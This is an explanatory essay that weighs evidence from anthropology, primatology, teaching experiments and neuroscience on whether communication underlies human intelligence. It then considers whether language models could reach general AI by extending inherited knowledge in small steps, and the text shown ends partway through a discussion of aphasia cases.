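# Is communication the core of human intelligence, and could small improvements on existing knowledge lead to general AI?

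## The claim and what it assumes

Humans solve problems that no other animal can, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit the individual brain, either its size or its ability to reason. Others credit communication, meaning the passing of information between minds by speech, sign, writing, demonstration or teaching. On that view, people are capable mainly because they inherit what others have already worked out. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on a large share of what people have written down, so in a sense they inherit this knowledge too. Perhaps they could reach general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of problems including unfamiliar ones, by extending that knowledge in small steps.

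Lupyan et al. (2026) point out in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that AI research long treated language as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent system would one day solve, and not as a way of making a system intelligent. They suspect that this was backward, and that language may hold the key both to more general AI and to central parts of human intelligence. That is close to the whole claim, but they do not argue that small steps from existing knowledge would then take a machine to general AI. A forerunner, *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), named communication and learning as the two fundamental characteristics of an intelligent machine. The goal was a machine that could pick up a new concept through communication about as fast as a person with the same background. The plan proceeded in small steps, but these were stages in building the machine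 and not discoveries that the machine would make.

By 2026 the argument had reached the newspapers, and much of it was about definitions. The columnist Thorbecke, in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, traces the enthusiasm for language models to a long habit of linking language with intelligence, and notes that Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, still comes up in debates about AI. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* presents the opposing argument of Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, that language and intelligence are different. A commentary in Nature declared that machines had already achieved general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputed its whole approach, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*,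 objected that it redefined the term.

### Five premises

Put as an argument, the claim needs five premises:

1. Most human problem-solving power comes from inherited knowledge, not from individual ability.
2. Communication carries that inheritance between people and across generations.
3. The inheritance grew by small steps, as people altered or combined what they already had and kept what worked.
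4. A machine can absorb the inheritance from text and other records.
5. A machine can take further small steps from there, and keep the good ones.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) hold premises 1 to 3 in nearly this form in *What Makes Us Smart?*. They attribute human brilliance to communities sharing information over generations, not to innate brainpower, and they describe inventions as incremental steps that recombine existing ideas. Part of their evidence is that several people often arrive at the same invention or idea independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection. This is good evidence that the necessary ideas were already available, but weaker evidence about how much ability it took to combine them, since many other people had access to the same ideas and did not combine them.

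Premise 1 also depends on what "problem-solving power" covers. Henrich and Muthukrishna count people as smarter when they are better at solving the problems they face in their society and environment, whatever the source of the improvement. That includes learned tools such as arithmetic and fractions. They observe that schoolchildren use such tools to handle problems that would have seemed impossible to the cleverest people in earlier societies. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean only what a brain can do before it is taught anything will reject premise 1 without looking at the evidence.

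There is a gap between premises 2 and 4. Communication includes an apprentice watching a master, and much of what the apprentice learns is never written down. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research by Hidalgo, Hausmann and colleagues, who found that countries rarely break into an industry unless they already have related ones. The researchers attribute this to tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through hands-on training and contact with experts. If much of the knowledge we inherit is tacit, people could communicate all of it to each other, but a machine could still learn only part of it from text. Video and measurements might narrow the gap, which is why premise 4 mentions other records.

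Another gap lies between premises 3 and 5. Premise 3 concerns the history of products, in which each new tool or theorem looks much like the one before, while premise 5 concerns an ability. That ability, which could be called incremental extrapolation, is solving a new problem by slightly changing or combining known solutions, keeping what works and repeating. A change that looks small in the finished product may have taken years of thought, so a history of small changes does not show that each was easy to find. Keeping what works also requires a verifier, which is anything that can check a proposed solution, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an experiment.

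### Three readings of "core"

The claim that communication is the core of human intelligence can mean at least three things. Suppose an engineer wants to design a one-litre can that uses the least metal. She writes the area of metal as a function of the can's radius, differentiates, sets the derivative to zero and finds that the can should be as tall as it is wide. What did communication contribute to her solution?

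Language might be the medium a person thinks in. Her reasoning would then be a kind of inner speech, and a stroke that took away her language would also take away her ability to do calculus. Watumull defends a similar position in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and that its first use is for communicating with oneself. This position is hard to combine with the claim that communication between minds is the core of intelligence, because Watumull denies that language is for communication, or for anything else. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, reject the idea that language is the medium of thought, partly because some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still do mathematics.

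Or communication might have helped her develop the ability to think in this way. If so, a stroke that damaged her language in middle age could leave her calculus largely intact, but she would have struggled to learn calculus if she had grown up without language, even with a patient teacher and good diagrams. Lupyan et al. give number words as an example. Hardly anyone could invent them, but nearly everyone learns them easily. People without them struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count. Lupyan et al. think that language continues to help in adulthood as well, though they do not hold that thought must be in words. Fedorenko and colleagues are doubtful. They accept that growing up without language does harm and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they point out that people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics and gain sophisticated knowledge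 of the world.

On the channel reading, communication gave her calculus but did not change her ability to reason. Without language she might have reasoned just as well, but with much less knowledge to draw on. The calculus she learned builds on algebra, decimals and a numeral system that developed largely in India and passed through Persia and the Islamic world to Europe. Elites there resisted both the numerals and the zero. Nobody works all of that out alone in one lifetime. If a teacher could convey it another way, with symbols and demonstrations, she could learn it without language.

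Fedorenko and colleagues accept the channel reading. They think it unlikely that humans could have succeeded as they did without cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that build up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone, and they credit language with making that culture possible. Critics of language models like to cite their paper, but it is no objection to premises 1 and 2, which depend only on the channel reading.

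The choice of reading matters more for the machine. If language were the medium of thought, a machine that had mastered language would have mastered what thoughts are made of, and premise 5 would look fairly safe. If language is only a channel, text gives a machine things to think about, but the ability to think has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from how its developers train it.

### How developers train a language model

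A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

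Lupyan et al. note that learning to follow "Good" with "morning" takes little more than counting. But if a text gives the derivative of a function that appears nowhere else in the training data, a network can predict it reliably only if something inside the network works like the rule for differentiating. More generally, they think a powerful enough network learns both the statistics of the text and much of the structure that produced it, namely the world as people see it. This is a strong form of premise 4. They add that models see orders of magnitude more language than any person does.

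Most of the training is prediction. Developers then show the model a much smaller set of examples of what they want, such as how to summarise a document. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions or answers and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. Integrals suit this method because they can be hard to find, but a program can check a proposed answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that pass.

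The difference matters for premise 5. Text prediction rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, while reinforcement learning can reward an answer that nobody has written, if a verifier exists. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) raises the open question of whether the newer models, trained by trial and error, are doing what language models have always done with more data, or something different in kind.

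### Two definitions of general intelligence

The destination is as disputed as the route. One definition equates general intelligence with broad competence. For Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, an artificial general intelligence is a system that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. To make this measurable they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. It gives them ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

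- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Inherited knowledge earns many of the points on this scale. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, now an old model, nine out of ten for general knowledge and full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got seven for on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that learned habits alone cannot solve, and zero for storing new long-term memories. They compare the model with one educated person and expressly exclude the combined knowledge of all such people. Someone who accepts premise 1 might find that standard odd, since the premise implies that most human power lies in combined knowledge.

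The rival definition, from the AI researcher François Chollet, is about learning. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks, a wording quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). The definition allows for what the learner already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks lie from the old. If two students start from the same point and reach equal skill in calculus, one after twenty hours of study and the other after a thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition. On this view, benchmarks measure the wrong thing because, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Chollet's argument, a developer with enough training data can give a system skill without giving it any general ability to reason.

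According to The Decoder's article *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, holds that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills.

Under the learning definition, absorbing inherited knowledge is not by itself evidence of intelligence, because Chollet controls for knowledge and practice. Likewise, if premise 1 is true, most of what lets people solve problems is skill they acquired from others, and only the rest is intelligence in Chollet's sense. So a machine might meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition by way of premises 4 and 5 but still not meet Chollet's, if it needed far more practice than a person to learn each new skill.

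### Either half without the other

Premises 1 to 3 are about people, premises 4 and 5 are about machines, and neither group implies the other. If premise 1 were false, and humans owed their success mainly to better individual brains, the textbooks those brains produced would still exist. A machine could learn calculus from one, try variations and keep those that a verifier passed, whether Newton was a lone genius or built on a long series of earlier discoveries. Losing premise 3 would weaken the argument more. If human knowledge had grown by great leaps, a machine might still reach general intelligence through small steps, since it can try so many of them, but history would no longer give any reason to expect it.

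The human half of the claim could also be true while the machine half is false. The forum post *Is there a culture overhang?* describes one way this could happen. It suggests that culture has adapted to be easy for humans to learn, pass on and recombine. If AI works on similar principles, a machine trained on culture should quickly catch up with the best of human knowledge and then find it harder to go further. Premise 4 would then hold, but premise 5 would fail or hold only weakly. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models with writing, print and internet search, as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to regard the models primarily as intelligent agents. If they are right, a model could hold much of human knowledge without extending it, as a library does.

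*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a related distinction between having the products of cultural transmission and taking part in it, which means inheriting knowledge, reinterpreting it and adding to it. Current systems have the products in a limited form. The paper concedes that it is harder to establish whether general intelligence requires taking part.

A person can accept the claim about human intelligence and leave the claim about AI open, as Henrich does. In the interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described future AIs that copy everything they know, communicate without words and number in the billions. Henrich saw great potential for expanding the collective brain, Muthukrishna and Henrich's name for a connected population that produces innovations no member could produce alone. But he had no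 "strong opinions" about the scenarios, and he worried that such a system would lack the copying errors, chance meetings and outside shocks that have contributed to human invention. He also doubts that any single general ability serves people in every environment; the herders he studies in northern Namibia, for example, need above all to cross a landscape without getting lost.

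## The case that communication made humans intelligent

If people owe most of their abilities to what others have passed on to them, a young child should differ from an ape mainly in how well it learns from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. It draws on the view of childhood held by one of them, the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Every child is born into a group that already has its own tools, symbols and customs, and needs certain skills to learn them, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing finger or guessing what somebody is trying to do. Tomasello and colleagues think adults have algebra and carpentry because these skills appear so early. They write that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the mental abilities that set humans apart. They call this account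 the cultural intelligence hypothesis. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* quotes Tomasello on the underlying capacity, "shared intentionality", which lets people working together "share psychological states with one another".

The rival view starts from the fact that human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the great apes. If the extra tissue simply makes people better at thinking, with better memory, faster learning and sounder inferences, children should beat apes by about the same margin at everything.

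### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up around people. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after the tester moved it, and six concerned other minds. The figures are the share of correct answers.

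| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. The gap was widest in social learning, where participants could learn to solve a simple but not obvious problem by watching someone else solve it. "Theory of mind" here meant following a person's gaze and working out what they had tried and failed to do.

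The tie in the physical tasks depends partly on a single trial. The children were clearly ahead on three of the four causality tasks: finding a reward from the noise it made, finding it from the way it changed the look of its hiding place, and telling useful tools from useless ones. The chimpanzees did better on the fourth, pulling in a reward with a stick. Each participant tried this only once, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. Without that trial, the children's average for causality rises to 80% and the chimpanzees' falls to 63%. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one special case. That would be a kind of reasoning, which would support their opponents' view. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the ability evolved for understanding people and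 spread to objects later, but testing living toddlers cannot show which came first. The gap in the social tasks is more secure. Leaving out social learning, which had only three trials, narrows it from 38 points to 20.

Another objection is that humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the apes dealt with a human or with their own kind, and that the children were shyer of new people and objects than the apes were. But they also say they chose the social tasks for their relevance to human culture. *The lemur baseline* reports that when researchers gave the same tests to lemurs, seven species, from chimpanzees to mouse lemurs, differed on the physical tasks but not significantly on the social ones. The more likely explanation seems to be that the social tasks mostly measure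 fluency in human signals and miss much of what apes can do among themselves, though chimpanzees may really be no better than mouse lemurs at learning from others. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked in anticipation towards where someone wrongly believed an object was.

The children had also been talking for a year, so some of their lead may come from practice at being taught rather than inborn skill. That matters a good deal for an evolutionary theory, but less for premise 2, since practice at being taught is also communication.

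### King William Island

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that even the simplest foraging societies depend on more knowledge than any member could work out alone. They write that humans may be smarter than other animals, but "none of us is nearly smart enough to acquire all of the information" needed to live in even one habitat.

Their main example is the Inuit of the central Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. Seals are the winter food, and a seal keeps several breathing holes open in the ice. The hunters choose a spot where snow covers the ice, because otherwise the seals would hear footsteps. A hunter opens a hole with the butt of the harpoon, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan the thrust. He covers most of the hole with snow again,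 hangs a bit of down over the gap, and stands still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moves, he strikes. The harpoon head comes off in the seal but stays attached to a line of braided sinew, which he holds until the animal tires. He also needs layered caribou-skin clothes with waterproof stitching, a snow house with a heat-saving entrance, and, because there are no trees for firewood, a soapstone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick.

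In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced polar traveller, sailed into the Arctic with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. No British polar expedition had been better equipped. It had a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. In 1846 the ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and tried to walk out, and all of them died, from starvation and scurvy and perhaps also from lead in their tinned food. The name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and the Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, while Franklin's men had about two years to learn how to live there.

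In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island and stayed for two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from skins, catch seals and handle sled dogs. His crew survived and became the first to complete the passage.

Boyd and colleagues see this as a natural experiment that has happened many times, in which equally intelligent people in the same place lack only the local knowledge. But Franklin's men differed from the Netsilik in other ways too. The Netsilik lived in small groups, in a habitat that Boyd and colleagues describe as unproductive even by Arctic standards, while Franklin had the crews of two ships to feed. Better hunting might have saved only some of them. The sailors' own culture had also taught them to rely on ships and tinned food.

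The case of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland avoids these problems. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost the kayak, the bow and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled nearby streams. They knew the Arctic well and remembered that these tools had existed, but still could not recreate them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with all three, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers began to grow again. The case illustrates premise 1 well, although one small group can only show that ingenuity sometimes fails, not how often.

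### What if reasoning does the work?

The psychologists Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides put individual reasoning at the centre of human intelligence. Boyd and colleagues, who dispute this view, summarise it as the claim that other animals have "dedicated intelligence", mental machinery suited to particular problems in particular places, while only humans evolved "improvisational intelligence". On this view, people build mental models of cause and effect and use them to invent traps, tools and poisons as needed. Humans therefore occupy a "cognitive niche", and learning from others makes it easier to live in, because one person can work out a trap and everyone else can copy it.

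Tooby and Cosmides also give culture a role. With Clark Barrett, they wrote that the mechanisms for passing on knowledge "coevolved with improvisational intelligence", and that the knowledge builds up. So the two camps agree on quite a lot. They disagree about whether good ideas come from somebody's understanding, which then spreads, or from generations of people who copied what worked and changed it a little.

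Boyd and colleagues object that copying does a population no good if all it does is save people the effort of learning for themselves. Suppose the right hunting technique is worth 10 units of food and working it out uses up 4, so that someone who works it out nets 6. Someone who copies uses up none and nets 10 if the technique is right. Copiers do very well while they are rare, so copying spreads. But soon copiers are copying other copiers, and the person at the start of the chain may have learned the technique before the herds moved or the climate changed. Copying keeps spreading until only 60% of copiers have a technique that still works. They then net 6 on average, the same as everyone else, and the population is exactly as well off as it was before anyone copied. Boyd and colleagues conclude that culture helps only if it improves the supply of ideas. It might let people trust their own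 judgement when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not, or let each generation start with the last one's best bow instead of a stick.

The argument is sound for copiers who never check what they copy. A critic could reply that people who understand a trap will notice when it has stopped working, and that improvisational intelligence is for noticing such failures.

So a lot depends on whether people understand what they inherit, and Boyd and colleagues have evidence that they often don't. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women away from fish species that can carry dangerous toxins. The women all know the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them. Cooks in the Americas put chilli in meat dishes, even though the plant evolved its burn to keep mammals away. The chilli probably protected people from food poisoning, though nobody knew about microbes. When an adult includes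 pointless steps in opening a puzzle box, children copy them, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and open the box more efficiently. Copying every step would be a sensible way to learn a recipe whose workings nobody can explain.

Taboos and recipes are convenient examples, though, because a person can follow them without thinking. The seal hunter inherited his method, but he has to reason every time he uses it. He feels out the chamber under the ice, which he cannot see, and plans his thrust using a mental model of it. Boyd and colleagues accept that flexible thinking matters and that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. But they argue that chimpanzees are also much cleverer than monkeys, and this has not led them to spread across the globe.

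### Teaching people to break flint

Neither Franklin nor the Fijian taboos can show how much language contributes, since language came bundled with everything else. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, separated the channels in an experiment. They taught 184 students to make Oldowan tools, the sharp flakes that human ancestors were striking from stones 2.5 million years ago. The trick is to hit a flint core near its edge, at a suitable angle, with a hammerstone. Each student learned under one of five conditions:

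- **Flakes only:** the learner saw the tutor's finished flakes but not the tutor.
- **Watching:** the learner saw the tutor work but could not interact.
- **Basic teaching:** the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip.
- **Gesture:** both could use any gestures, silently.
- **Speech:** both could also talk.

After five minutes of learning, each student made as many good flakes as possible from a fresh core, and in the teaching conditions then taught the next student. Tutors in those conditions earned more if their pupils did well. An expert taught the first person in each chain, and these are the estimates for that first person:

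| | Flakes only | Watching | Basic teaching | Gesture | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes usable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Total quality score | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| Chance that a blow yields a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Watching an expert was hardly better than seeing the flakes. Active teaching helped, and teaching with speech helped most. Morgan and colleagues think labels such as "platform angle" are part of the reason, because they point to something that is hard to see in a fast movement, and learners can reuse them when teaching others.

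The advantage faded as the lesson passed from student to student, and by the fifth person the groups performed about equally well. People talked less, and more of what they said was wrong. Advice about the angle soon disappeared, while advice about the edge lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues blame the five-minute lessons, which is reasonable because real knappers train for years, but speech without practice was still not enough to pass a simple skill through five people.

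Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, doubted that speech was what helped learners. Nobody in Morgan's experiment had to learn from speech alone, so they added that condition. Their 71 students had average quality scores of 1.7 with no instruction, 3.0 with gesture alone, 2.1 with speech alone and 3.8 with both. Students taught by speech alone did not do significantly better than those who received no instruction. Adding speech to gesture made no significant difference either, but only eleven students received both, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Their average was higher than the gesture group's on three of the four measures. Cataldo and colleagues also say that speech did not significantly beat gesture on any single measure in the earlier experiment, though Morgan and colleagues base their claim on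 the six measures taken together.

This dispute does little to weaken the claim that communication matters, because pointing and demonstrating count as communication. It is a bigger problem for premise 4, because speech alone was the condition in the two experiments most like a written text, and it was close to useless for this manual skill. The same result is unlikely for calculus. Both experiments are also limited in what they can show about human minds in general, because all the students had grown up with language, whichever channel they were allowed to use during the experiment.

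### Brains and culture growing together

Morgan and colleagues propose that reasoning and culture each drove the other, so it may be a mistake to ask which came first. Once human ancestors depended on stone tools, those who taught and learned well had an advantage. This favoured better communication, which made more difficult tools possible, and the cycle repeated. Their results fit this account because performance tended to improve with each richer form of communication, so speech could have evolved in steps. But Oldowan tools hardly changed for some 700,000 years. The researchers suggest that poor transmission held the tools back, but allow that technical understanding and the ability to plan may also have been missing, so the cognitive niche could still be a substantial part of the explanation.

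In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model and a computer simulation. They assume that large brains have disadvantages, but that a larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or have offspring. Animals in the model can learn by themselves or from others. Under narrow conditions, a loop begins in which accumulating knowledge favours brains that are better at learning from others, and those brains accumulate more knowledge. Childhood lengthens to make time for learning. For the loop to begin, copying must be accurate relative to how well individuals learn by themselves, and learners must have a choice of whom to copy. Somebody also has to discover the first things worth copying, which Muthukrishna and colleagues call a bootstrapping problem.

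Henrich, another member of that team, thinks the loop explains why human brains tripled in size over the last two million years. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* he describes language as a product of the same process rather than a separate invention that started it. People probably began with a few hand gestures, then added more symbols, then rules for combining them, and each improvement let them pass on more.

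Orangutans offer a small test of the idea that learning from others also makes a species better at learning alone. Sumatran orangutans are sociable in the wild, while their Bornean relatives are more solitary. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, under similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues call their idea the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the same name Herrmann and colleagues use, but they propose that culture improves individual learning as well, which is nearly what Herrmann and colleagues set out to deny. The comparison cannot settle much, because it covers only one pair of species, and Sumatra and Borneo differ in other ways.

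Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, points to a paradox here. An animal that can copy others has less need to think, so culture might just as well have made animals less intelligent. Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines*, argue that a good theory should explain general intelligence in every species that has it and predict how to build it in machines. They find the cultural hypothesis of little use for that.

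If brains and culture did grow together, premise 1 needs rewording. It contrasts inherited knowledge with individual ability, but absorbing a large body of inherited knowledge is itself an individual ability, and a biologically demanding one. Boyd and colleagues note that people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and have failed, so a chimpanzee living with the Netsilik would not have learned to make a harpoon.

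### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn

Two experiments published in 2024 contradict the view, held by many researchers until recently, that only humans can learn from others what they could not discover for themselves. One well-known version of that view is the "zone of latent solutions", which University of St Andrews' *Do as I do* (2024) describes in connection with great apes. On this account, an ape that seems to have copied a trick could have come up with it alone, and seeing others do it only made the ape more likely to do so.

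van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get at some peanuts, as Scientific American explains, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and put the ball in it, and then close the drawer. The animals had everything they needed for three months, and none managed it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned.

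*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Training a demonstrator took about two days, and worked only when the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. They then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators, and five learned the whole sequence without a reward for the first step.

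The bees' success is more impressive than the way they learned. All five that succeeded had followed a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately all failed. A bee that stays close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes nearly the same movements and finds sugar at the end, and Bridges and colleagues accept that this requires no deliberate imitation. Neither species invented anything, since humans supplied the solution in both experiments. The experiments therefore show that these animals can learn a skill they could not invent themselves, but leave open whether they would ever produce such a skill and build on it.

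Evidence from the wild suggests that some animals may have cumulative culture. When people moved bighorn sheep into areas that had lost their herds, the sheep did not migrate at first. Over several generations they travelled further and became better at finding grass on the higher slopes, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, which rates the evidence for cumulative culture in animals as tentative. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* calls that evidence limited, circumstantial and contested.

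Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that animals also build on what earlier generations did and copy it accurately, so neither ability can explain why humans came to dominate. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and grow more complex, and chimpanzee tool use that goes back thousands of years or more. Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture is different because it is open-ended, meaning that new possibilities keep appearing, while animal traditions eventually run out of them.

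This reply to the animal studies also somewhat weakens the communication view. Boyd and colleagues relied on a "sharp break" between humans and other animals in cultural learning, and if the break lies in open-endedness, good copying is not enough to explain it. Van Leeuwen similarly says in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* that humans are much more inclined than chimpanzees to learn from each other, but that the main causes of the difference in culture may lie "in different domains altogether". Language could explain why human culture is open-ended, since people can combine words to describe things that nobody has yet made or seen, but so could the causal reasoning that Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides had in mind.

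## The case that thinking does not depend on language

Language and causal reasoning can be rival explanations of human culture only if they are separate abilities. On the medium reading they are not, because people reason in words, and whatever gave humans language gave them reasoning too. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that if this is right, people who lose their language should also lose every kind of thinking that depends on it, and the brain areas that handle language should be active whenever a healthy person thinks in those ways. If language is also enough for thinking, people with intact language should be able to think well.

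To test the prediction about brain areas, researchers first locate each person's language network. They use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan the person reading sentences and then nonwords such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". The network consists of the areas that respond more to the sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to speech, writing and sign, and is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it. It also responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to words than to nonwords, so it seems to handle both grammar and word meanings. If people think in language, this network should be active when they think.

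According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, hold things in working memory, read computer code or work out what somebody else believes. These tasks rely on other networks. One of them, the multiple demand network, consists of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task, and people with damage to it become worse at solving unfamiliar problems. One exception is thinking about pictures of events, which activates the language network, though less than reading descriptions of the same events does. Yet people with aphasia did as well as anyone else on a nonverbal test of this kind of understanding. The language network can therefore be active during a task that does not require it, so brain scans alone cannot show what people could do without language.

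Besides doing mathematics, some people with severe aphasia can still plan ahead, reason about cause and effect, find their way around and understand that another person holds a false belief. One clear case is enough to show that an ability does not need language, at least in an adult. Conversely, some people reason poorly after brain damage but keep full command of language. Fedorenko and colleagues add that people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, can have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language.

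### Rules, syllogisms and patterns

This evidence was weakest on formal logic, where many philosophers expected language to matter most. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, a team led by Fedorenko (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) scanned 29 adults, who each did one or more of three kinds of logic task.

In the rule-induction task, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule. If 5 7 becomes 7 5 7, the rule could be to copy the last number to the front or to mirror the list around its first number. A longer list such as 8 6 3 separates the two, because copying gives 3 8 6 3 and mirroring gives 3 6 8 6 3. Participants worked through eight lists for each rule and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then saw the rule and applied it to two more lists. Applying a rule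 involves the same digits and typing as looking for one, so any extra activity during the search should come from the reasoning.

The syllogisms came in an easier and a harder form. An easier one might be "If the block is large, it isn't yellow. The block is large. Therefore, it isn't yellow." The harder form requires reasoning backwards from the same first premise: "The block is yellow. Therefore, it isn't large." Half the problems used nonwords in place of "block" and "large". In the matrix task, participants looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that broke the rule. The easier versions took little reasoning because the odd one out was obvious.

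The table shows how much more the language network responded to the first condition in each pair, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal.

| Comparison | People scanned | Extra response |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than nonwords | 29 | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule rather than applying it | 17 | 0.26 |
| Harder rather than easier syllogisms | 23 | −0.04 |
| Harder rather than easier patterns | 17 | 0.15 |

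Only the differences for sentences and for rules were statistically significant, and the difference for rules was about a sixth the size of the one for sentences. Even while people searched for a rule, their language network responded no more than it did to nonwords. The multiple demand network responded strongly to the search for rules and to the harder patterns. It did not respond more to harder syllogisms than to easier ones, but several other frontal and parietal areas did. Logical reasoning therefore doesn't seem to be a single ability either.

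The syllogism result is the least conclusive of the three. Both forms produced a strong response in the language network, since participants had to read them. Subtracting one response from the other removes the effect of reading, but it would also remove any reasoning in words shared by both forms. Still, harder deduction put no detectable extra load on the language network, which is difficult to explain if people deduce in sentences.

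### Two men with severe aphasia

Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, who had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal areas. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great trouble telling who had splashed whom in the sentence "The diver splashed the dolphin".

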